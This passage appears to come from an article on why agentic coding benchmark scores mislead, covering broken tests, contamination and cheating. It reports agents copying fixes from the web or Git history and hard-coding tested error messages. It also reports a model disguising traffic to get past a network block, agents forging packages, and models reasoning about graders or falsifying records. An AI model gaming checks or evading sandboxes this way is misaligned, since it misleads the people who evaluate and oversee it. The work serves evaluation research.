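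The day after OpenAI's announcement, an independent auditor who had checked 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro warned people not to switch to it. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion. An automated filter checked the statements, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed. In the first, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%).

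OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't mention | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Too high |
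| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The prompt specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

Some tasks that the engineers judged broken can still be passed, so subtracting the broken tasks from 100% doesn't give a ceiling for honest scores. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but the best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if the model passed all 482 that the engineers had not judged broken, it must also have passed at least 105 of the 249 that they had. Low test coverage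 can explain some of these passes, since it was the engineers' most common complaint about 69 tasks. The other passes, at least 36, were on tasks with different flaws. The model may have guessed the missing requirement or been exposed to the solution before, or the engineers may have been too severe.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro about five months after making it.

### Why the estimates differ

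Another independent auditor reviewed all of SWE-bench Pro and estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because their statements were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. The auditor reported the problem in the benchmark's online repository and said nobody had replied.

The gap between this estimate and OpenAI's comes largely from the definition of a broken task. OpenAI counts a task with low-coverage tests as broken, even though an agent can solve it. Without the tasks whose main flaw was low coverage, the agent-assisted figure falls from 27.4% to 23.3%, which is inside the independent range, and the engineers' figure falls from 34.1% to 24.7%, which is just above it.

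Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2 and repaired or removed 480 of them (66%). They looked for anything that could keep a grade from reflecting the quality of the solution, including instructions that leaked the tests and faults in the computing environment. Many tasks worth repairing would not count as broken under a stricter definition.

| Audit | Tasks examined | What it counted | Share |
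|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original SWE-bench | 1,699 chosen at random | Serious objection from any of three reviewers | 68.3% |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | Serious flaw in tests or statement | 59.4% (16.4% of all 500) |
| Wang and colleagues, Verified | All 500 | Mismatch between issue and pull request | 13.6% |
| OpenAI, Pro, agent-assisted | 286 flagged by a filter | Broken, including low coverage | 27.4% of all 731 |
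| OpenAI, Pro, engineers | The same 286 | Broken, including low coverage | 34.1% of all 731 |
| Independent audit, Pro | All 731 | Unsolvable | 15–24% |
| Dan and colleagues, Pro | All 731 | Repaired or removed | 66% |

Both of OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Pro could also be too low, because its reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter was most likely to miss tasks with lenient tests, since it relied partly on models' attempts, and an incomplete solution that passes every test leaves no failure to investigate. The auditor who checked 100 random tasks found that lenient tests were the most common problem.

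### Tests written to confirm one change

Both kinds of error come from the tests' original purpose. The developer who wrote `get_annotation` needed a test to confirm that the function worked and to catch later changes that broke it. The test could require that exact name because the function already had it, and it could leave some behavior unchecked because a maintainer would read the code before accepting it. OpenAI makes the first of these points, saying that such tests validate a specific change and don't set a standard for every possible solution.

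A benchmark takes the test out of its original setting and makes it the only basis for grading. The test then fails some good work because it depends on one developer's choices, and passes some bad work because it doesn't check for every fault.

Issues lose their context in a similar way, because the agent gets only the opening post. That post often starts a discussion in which maintainers ask for details and change their minds about what the software should do. Wang and colleagues found that in 12 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the person who reported the problem supplied needed details only later in the discussion. In another six, the pull request addressed a new problem that came up there.

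Jatin Ganhotra named the most common form of this problem in an April 2026 blog post, *Hidden naming contracts in SWE-agent benchmarks*. As *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* summarises it, a hidden naming contract exists when a test requires a name from the reference solution that appears in neither the issue nor the existing code. If the name were in either place, an agent could copy it from the issue or find it by searching the project. The pylint task has such a contract.

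A program can check most of this definition automatically, which makes naming contracts easier to find than other missing requirements. Leaving them out can also make a model fail tasks it could otherwise solve. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved three of 40 Java tasks from the benchmark Multi-SWE-bench without hints, and 13 when given declarations for the names shared by the code and the tests. But GPT 5.6 Luna gained nothing from the same kind of hint on 40 tasks from FEA-Bench, so a benchmark can contain many such names without their absence changing how many tasks a model solves.

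### When the tests check too little

Low test coverage raises scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. In one SWE-bench Pro task, from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation token and no email address. The hidden tests always supply an email address, so an agent could leave out the main feature and still pass.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong submissions that had passed the original tests. About 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had such lenient tests.

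Work can also pass every reasonable test and still be unacceptable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked maintainers to review agents' solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The tests therefore leave out much of what maintainers judge. The result doesn't show that agents are worse than human developers, because the agents had one attempt, while developers usually get feedback and revise their work.

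The two kinds of error don't simply cancel out. If a model does correct work on a share p of tasks, and the tests reject a share r of correct solutions and accept a share a of incorrect ones, its score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the tests reject 20% of correct solutions and accept 10% of incorrect ones. A weak model that correctly solves 30% of tasks scores 31%, which looks accurate. A strong model that correctly solves 90% scores 73%. The benchmark has reduced a true difference of 60 points to 42.

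Strict tests therefore lower the scores of the best models most, because those models produce the most correct work that the tests can wrongly reject. This helps explain why flaws that mattered little in 2024 had become a serious obstacle by 2026. It also means that the same tests can give accurate scores for one generation of models and badly wrong ones for the next.

### What a checklist can catch

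*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, which is meant to find such faults before a benchmark is released. The checklist is built around two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being measured. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the agent did the task.

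Under the checklist, designers who use hidden tests should have people verify the tests and should measure the tests' quality, for example by how much of the code the tests run. Designers should also keep the answers out of the agent's reach, confirm that every task is solvable, provide an automatic solver that passes, and investigate surprising results, such as a strong agent repeatedly failing an easy task.

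Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. Some of the graders checked too little:

- In τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline test that Claude Opus 4.5 got around, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should refuse them. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing at all passes these tasks, and its 38% beats the score of an agent based on GPT-4o.
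- KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random numbers, but always arranged in the same shapes. Code that would fail on other shapes passed, which inflated the rate of correct solutions by about 31 percentage points.

Errors in a benchmark can also make scores too low. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section were broken because the live websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 points.

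Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which was not among the ten. One of its attacks makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP. The original grader looked only for that word in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, whether or not the database paused.

Running an agent that does nothing is a very easy way to find graders that are too lenient, and UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* tells designers to report the results of such trivial agents. This can't reveal graders that are too strict, because a fair grader would fail the agent too.

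Most of the checklist's other items for hidden tests are also better at detecting leniency than excessive strictness. The pylint test could run every line of the reference solution and still reject an agent's solution for using a different name. An automatic solver that submits the reference solution would pass, since the test was written for that solution. Human review is the item most likely to catch the problem, but three developers had approved the pylint task. Reviewers who can see the reference solution may find its choices more obvious than they are.

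It is better to have someone who hasn't seen the reference solution attempt the task, and Dan and colleagues validated each of their repairs to SWE-bench Pro this way. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that AI agents had flagged in the benchmark. The revised benchmark keeps 642 of the original 731 tasks.

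## Contamination: agents that already know or can look up the answers

Even a fair and thorough hidden test gives a misleading score if the agent already has a solution that passes it. Any benchmark with a reference solution has this weakness, because its designers made sure the reference solution passes. In GameLogicBench, for example, an agent that copies the original code of an open-source game will pass without knowing the secret scenarios.

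An agent that finds a solution during the run usually leaves a trace in the transcript, such as a command or a web request, but a solution memorised in training can look exactly like good work. The two problems also need different remedies, because disconnecting the agent from the internet doesn't remove what it memorised, and using a new task doesn't stop the agent from looking up a solution that is already online.

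### Getting models to reveal what they remember

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to check whether other models had memorized the benchmark's tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference solution and tests. It then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the task. It could change its approach after each answer and even write the opening words of the other model's reply. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

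All three models reproduced details they hadn't been given. GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence about a login function that shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that Django's developers had added, including a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. Gemini received only a task ID and produced details of the task description and the corrected line of code.

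The Claude example is good evidence that Opus 4.5 had memorised part of the astronomy library Astropy, but not that it knew the solution to the task. Opus quoted several lines of Astropy's code word for word, including the comment above them, but the fix deletes those lines. It had recalled the code from before the fix, which any agent can read in the project's files.

OpenAI published examples of contamination but no overall rate. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one by having human experts question the models. The experts revealed each bug report a little at a time and noted when a model supplied a detail they hadn't yet shown it. Every model recalled something specific on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and part of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more convincing because the 65% includes cases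 where a model only named an affected file or function, which someone who knows Django well could often guess.

To separate memory from good guessing, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, compared tasks that models were more and less likely to have seen. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models couldn't see the code or even a list of files. OpenAI's o3 did best:

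| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues that don't mention a file path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

(These figures come from the paper's chart. Its text gives higher accuracy on the newer issues, which would make the decline smaller.)

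If o3 were relying only on general knowledge of how Django or SymPy is organised, it should do about as well on newer issues from those projects. The decline suggests that it had also memorised particular tasks. But SWE-bench Verified was screened to remove vague issues, and a clearer issue makes the right file easier to guess. That could explain some of the decline, particularly between the first two rows.

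Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked models to write them. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude Opus 4's code matched the reference solution, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues. In a third test, models continued the code from just before a change, and they reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't run the test on other benchmarks and a changed passage can be a single predictable line.

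### Why flawed tests favour models that have seen the answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's researchers had judged almost impossible. In one task, the agent must give Django's users a way to stop a set of web forms from creating new records. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1, and that "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

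So the model had identified one of the grader's hidden requirements without seeing the grader. It had apparently learned of the parameter from Django's public release notes, so keeping every copy of SWE-bench out of its training data would probably not have prevented this.

Under-specification and contamination make each other worse, because a model that remembers the test author's arbitrary choices will match them more often without being any better at programming.

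OpenAI found that 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were seriously flawed. Suppose the same share of a benchmark's tasks require something that the task statement omits, and two models each implement the right behaviour on 90% of all tasks. If the first model fails every flawed task and the second has memorised what those tasks require, the first scores about 75% and the second scores 90%, a gap of 15 points due entirely to memory.

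Under the same assumptions, a perfect programmer with no memory of the benchmark would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9% when OpenAI did its audit. Real flawed tasks aren't all impossible, so the true limit is probably higher. Still, as models run out of ordinary tasks, more of any further improvement has to come from flawed ones. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. But it didn't publish a comparison of pass rates on tasks a model remembered and tasks it didn't, so we don't know how large the effect was.

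### How much does memory raise scores?

A model may remember the solution to a task it could have solved anyway. To estimate how much familiarity helps, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified but kept the bugs and hidden tests the same. They renamed files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reworded the issues, and reordered and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did.

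| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by two points at most. The models therefore seem to benefit more from familiarity with the projects than from familiarity with the text of the issues. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same fix both times.

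The disguise may also have made the code harder for anyone to understand. For example, `QuerySet` describes a set of database results better than `LedgerSuite` does. Chen and colleagues checked for this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. That is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the same model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be fewer than five tasks, which this check could easily have missed. I would treat the drops in the table as an upper estimate of how much familiarity with these projects helps.

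An agent's familiarity with a codebase doesn't always make its score misleading. Someone who uses the agent to work on Django benefits from everything it remembers about Django. But the ordinary score will be too optimistic for a company with private code, because the agent wasn't trained on that code.

### Looking up the fix during the run

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 on its "Max" setting. The auditor read each transcript without knowing whether the attempt had passed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. It found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web in 57% of all attempts. In 9%, it searched the project's Git history (the record of changes to its code), which in some environments still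 contained the later commit that fixed the bug.

Agents sometimes also found the grader's materials. One found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error message the tests checked for. Keeping the tests out of the agents' environments did not help in these cases, because someone had published them elsewhere.

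When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This is a much smaller drop than one might expect from the 63%. The agent had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks, so it would have scored only about 32% if it couldn't have solved any of those by itself. It could apparently solve around three-quarters of them. Dan and colleagues found something similar while repairing SWE-bench Pro. A leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) when they blocked GitHub.

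Much of the copying therefore replaced work the models could have done themselves. It still inflated Opus 4.8's pass rate by about 14 points, and an evaluator would have learned very little from most of the successful transcripts about how the model finds bugs or how much a solution costs.

Lookups also changed the ranking of models. Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark with several programming languages:

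| Model and effort setting | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 points |

Cursor deserves credit for publishing these results, in which its own model, Composer 2.5, falls from second place to last among the five when the environment is sealed. Opus 4.6 rises from last to second.

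Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models look up answers more often. The Claude results fit this, but he notes that the GPT models don't show this increase, so ability can't be the whole explanation. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. Agents tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. A sealed environment also blocks documentation as well as solutions, so some of each drop may come from losing legitimate help.

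Other results suggest that 63% is not typical. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, only 32 of its 642 attempts contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own project. They had removed the fixes from the Git history and used a different setup, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Che and colleagues ran five combinations of model and scaffold on the GameLogicBench tasks set in existing game projects, once with network access and once without. Four of the five retrieved source code from the original projects, and all four scored higher with network access. Manual inspection found code copied directly from the originals.

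The copied code is better evidence of contamination than the scores are. If the network made no difference and ties were impossible, all four would still score higher by luck about one time in 16. With only 23 of these tasks, each one is worth more than four points. The instructions also differed slightly, because only the sealed runs had a note telling the agent to work from the files it had.

These weaknesses are common. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks in its tests leaked answers through project history or web search. CAISI has also caught agents looking up solutions in its own evaluations. The same leaks can do more lasting damage in training. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in SWE-bench environments that still contain the fixing commits can learn to look for them. It tracks Qwen3-32B's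 use of commands such as `git log --all` during training in uncorrected environments.

### Newly collected tasks

A model can't have memorised a solution written after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench applies this to programming contests by recording when each problem appeared, so an evaluator can count only those newer than the model's training data. SWE-rebench does the same for software projects by continually collecting new issues.

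Using new tasks is the most direct way to prevent agents from recalling answers, but its effect is hard to measure. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of the new SWE-rebench tasks. Memory may not explain all of this roughly 30-point difference, because the new tasks may also be harder.

The supply of new tasks is also small. With 110 tasks and a pass rate of 17%, the standard error is 3.6 points, so the test can't reliably distinguish two models that differ by five points. Chen and colleagues add that new collections cover a narrower range of issues. Scores are also harder to compare over time, since a model tested in March and one tested in September face different tasks. The evaluator can rerun the older model on the September tasks if its developer still offers it.

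Using new tasks does not stop agents from looking up the answers. SWE-rebench, like SWE-bench, takes its tests from an accepted fix, so the solution is usually public before any agent attempts the task. A task also stays new only for models whose training data ends before the task appeared.

### Private tasks

An evaluator can keep a task out of both training data and search results by never publishing it. OpenAI recommends this and cites its benchmark GDPval, in which professionals write original tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Cursor builds CursorBench from private code. Jain prefers this approach to sealing the environment because the agent can still use the web as it would in real work.

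SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 276 private tasks with their own leaderboard, and 858 tasks that Scale AI holds back without publishing results, according to Verdent, a company that sells coding agents. In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale AI's leaderboards, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones.

Those ten points could come from contamination or from harder private tasks. Comparing several models of similar ability would help distinguish the two. If harder tasks are the cause, most of the models should lose a similar amount, but a model that had memorised the public tasks should lose more than the others.

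The main drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them. Everything we know about flawed hidden tests in SWE-bench Pro comes from audits of its public tasks. The private ones may have the same flaws, and nobody outside Scale AI can find out. Readers have to trust a company even more when it tests its own products on a private benchmark.

Using a private task can also expose it. To test a commercial model, the evaluator normally has to send the task to the developer's servers, and from then on its secrecy depends on how the developer handles the data.

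### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark designers put in their files so that model developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. Adding one takes almost no effort and doesn't change the task, so the benchmark stays as realistic and open to scrutiny as before. If a model can recite the string, that is a sign that it has trained on marked files.

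OpenAI's audit recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that designers put their datasets behind passwords, but it gives no evidence of how well either works. Filtering depends on developers choosing to do it, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check.

A bigger problem for benchmarks built from public projects is that most copies of the answers don't carry the canary string. A canary in SWE-bench's files doesn't mark Django's own code, its release notes or a blog post about the bug, so `edit_only` would have got through a filter that looks for the string. Canary strings should work better for tasks written specially for the benchmark, because most copies will then come from a marked original. They don't stop an agent from finding the files during a run.

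### Sealed networks and removed history

Cursor's sealed environment replaces the project's Git history with a single commit before the agent starts, then restores the original for grading. It blocks all network access except to approved sites that supply software packages. Dan and colleagues go further and let the agent's environment contact only the server that runs the model. They also switch off the scaffold's web tools, which can run outside the sealed environment and so bypass its restrictions. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's server, and the system refused it.

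There is good evidence that sealing works against lookups. SWE-Bench Pro Verified is a separate repair of the benchmark. Dan and colleagues report that when its designers blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. If variation between runs alone had caused these changes, the two numbers should have been much closer.

Cutting agents off from the internet and the project's history makes a test less realistic, because programmers read documentation online and look through the history to learn why the code is written as it is. As a reasonable compromise, the software company Superconductor kept all the history from before the task, removed everything later and blocked GitHub. When it ran its tests again and checked the agents' logs, it found no trace of the later commits. Two agents, both from Cursor, noticed that the history stopped and tried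 to download more.

Blocking particular sites is riskier than allowing only approved ones, since a solution may exist on a site nobody thought to block, as with the copy of the benchmark in Cursor's audit. But tight access restrictions can prevent honest work too. In Dan and colleagues' tests, agents that couldn't download a package they needed sometimes forged one.

Scores from sealed and open runs also shouldn't appear in the same ranking, as the results for Composer 2.5 show. Evaluators need to report what the agent could access along with its score.

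Even a perfectly sealed test environment can't stop an agent from recalling answers it saw in training. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired and sealed version of SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models they tested, so some of that score may be recall. Using its interrogation method, OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix, but OpenAI tested older models. Running Opus 5 on disguised versions of the same projects, with the network still sealed, would give a better idea of how much it remembers.

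### When the style of a task gives the test away

An agent that has never seen a task may still recognise the kind of benchmark it comes from, and so suspect that an answer exists and that hidden tests will check for it. In one of Cursor's transcripts, an agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, couldn't reproduce the bug because the copy of jq in its environment was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and started searching for the solution.

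*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recognition of tests increases with model size. What the models are recognising is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) discusses Devbunova's work on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat mostly picked up the format of the prompt, but a genuine signal of being in a test remained when Devbunova varied the format independently of the context.

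Replacing the tasks in a well-known benchmark may not be enough if the new ones look the same. A private task with a pasted bug report, an old copy of a project and instructions not to edit the tests still resembles SWE-bench. Wording the task the way a colleague would ask for the work should make it harder to recognise. But different wording can also change how well an agent does, so the evaluator would have to use the same style for every model.

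## Records of real runs, and keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

The agent working on the jq bug wrote down its reasoning, so Cursor knew why it had started searching for a fix. Transcripts are the best evidence most evaluators have about how an agent earned its score. But a single task can use 100 million tokens or more, too many for a person to read, so evaluators increasingly have models read the transcripts.

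### What CAISI found in its old logs

Hamin and Edelman describe a tool CAISI built in 2025 that used models to search the transcripts of CAISI's past evaluations for cheating. People then checked every case in which a model seemed to have passed by cheating.

CAISI sorts cheating into two classes. Solution contamination covers solutions the agent finds during the run, but not answers memorised in training. Grader gaming means exploiting a gap in the automatic scoring.

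| Benchmark | Class of cheating | Share of logs with a pass earned by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles with a secret string to find) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed some cases. They are also averages over very different models. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. In those 2,490 attempts, CAISI found seven passes earned by cheating: five by o4-mini, two by o3, and none by the other three models.

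The higher rate on CVE-Bench probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. CAISI's results cover only 15 tasks, and several models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4, exploited the same few loopholes. A handful of badly protected tasks can account for most of the cheating on a benchmark.

NIST reports that failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models tested on Cybench tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. All five models tested on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests at least once, which had no effect because the grader restores the tests before scoring. The low rates of successful cheating are therefore partly due to the graders, and an evaluator who counted only successes would badly underestimate how often models try to cheat.

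### How well models review transcripts

CAISI recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models, which might flag every internet search or every solution that differs from the expected one. People then check the flags and narrow the instructions. CAISI also recommends using several reviewer models, because their disagreements often reveal an unclear rule. Reviewers did better when CAISI told them whether the attempt had passed, what the intended solution was, and what did not count as cheating.

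CAISI thinks evaluators should also publish transcripts, though they can do so for only some of the tasks to keep the rest hidden. The SWE-bench leaderboard already publishes transcripts, which let outsiders check later how much lookups in the project history had affected the rankings. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had it.

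*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* gives the best measurement of how accurate such reviews are. The researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan transcripts for four kinds of flaw in the benchmark itself, then compared the results with human labels on a sample of 742.

| Flaw | Caught by GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's flags that people confirmed | Caught by Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6's flags that people confirmed |
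|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can reach the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear what form the answer should take | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Agent can pass by guessing | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

When GPT-5.4 reported that an agent could reach the answer, it was wrong about three times in five, and it missed 30% of the real cases. Some of these percentages are very uncertain because they are based on few cases. For example, people confirmed only ten real cases of broken tools. The human labellers could also see the scanners' findings, which may have inflated the agreement between them.

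Many of the false alarms came from not knowing what a benchmark's designers intended. GPT-5.4 mistook τ2-bench's ordinary conversation between customer and agent for leaked information. Both scanners flagged nearly every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because its tasks involve looking for things the agent isn't supposed to have. This fits CAISI's experience that reviewers need to know the intended solution.

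The scanners found real flaws, including some that random manual checks would probably have missed. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind published research. One task required the agent to run three programs and report the label of the orange line in the final plot. The label was in the plotting code, so GPT-5.4 read it there and never ran the programs. The grading of other tasks was too strict, rejecting "light blue" when the expected answer was "blue".

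The study also estimates how many transcripts an evaluator has to check. Suppose a flaw affects 5% of transcripts and a scanner catches half of the cases. The chance that the scanner finds nothing in 120 transcripts is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%, so 120 clean transcripts are fairly good evidence that the flaw affects fewer than 5% of transcripts. But CAISI's rate for grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified was 0.2%. To rule out a rate that low with the same scanner, an evaluator would need about 3,000 clean transcripts.

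A scanner also can't find a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as a mistake in the scoring program that no agent has run into. The scanners raised more flags when an agent tried to get around the task, so a benchmark tested only on well-behaved agents may look sounder than it is. The researchers suggest running agents that deliberately look for weaknesses.

### How often agents reason about the grader

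Some transcripts include reasoning about a grader the agent has never seen. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured this in a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They call it metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They apply it to any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, even if the model is wrong about them.

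Researchers followed o3 through its capability training, before any safety training, and used a model to read its written reasoning. One test gave o3 a software task it could not complete, to see whether it would falsely claim success. In one transcript, o3 reasoned about whether "hidden tests" would run after it submitted and catch what it had done. Late in capability training, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 62.1% of attempts. The released version still did so in 58.3%.

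On a test that tempted the model to falsify records, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the same two versions, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether, after the later training, the model had stopped thinking about the grader or had only stopped writing about it.

Metagaming was much rarer in real use than in the tests. People confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. The tests were designed to put honesty in conflict with success, so they probably provoke far more metagaming than ordinary requests do.

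Neither set of figures is a good estimate for an ordinary coding benchmark. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of the researchers described the reasoning on plain bug-fixing tasks as "often pretty similarly obsessed with what the ‘grader’ wants and might check". The researcher gave no rate, and added that this observation did not settle whether the model reasoned that way as a means to some other end.

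*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that o3 and related models often considered looking for the grader's files and sometimes did so. The newer GPT-5.5 reasoned about graders less than the version of o3 from late in its training did.

Other studies report much lower rates, but they looked for written signs that a model suspected a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found these signs extremely rare in leading models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found none in about 97% of answers from Qwen models. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because an agent can think hard about what a grader will check without mentioning that it is in a test.

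### Beliefs about the grader that never reach the transcript

An agent may also act on a guess about the grader without writing the guess down. To detect this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about graders and observed how this affected the models' work (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

They used pairs of coding habits that don't matter much, such as two ways of writing a loop in Python: the ordinary for-loop and the more compact list comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on invented papers and news articles implying that graders reward comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. A second copy got the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

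grader gap = C₁ − C₂

where C₁ is how often the first copy used comprehensions and C₂ is how often the second did. If the first used them 70% of the time and the second 30% (invented figures), the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

The opposing preference is there to rule out other explanations. Without it, a model might write more comprehensions because it had just read so much about them, or because it assumed users wanted them too.

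The gap grew during o3's capability training. It stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership. The model's beliefs about what graders reward also affected more serious behaviour. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. Whether it kept its promise depended much more on these beliefs in the late training version than in the early one.

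To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The trained model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, which is good evidence that the method measures what it is supposed to.

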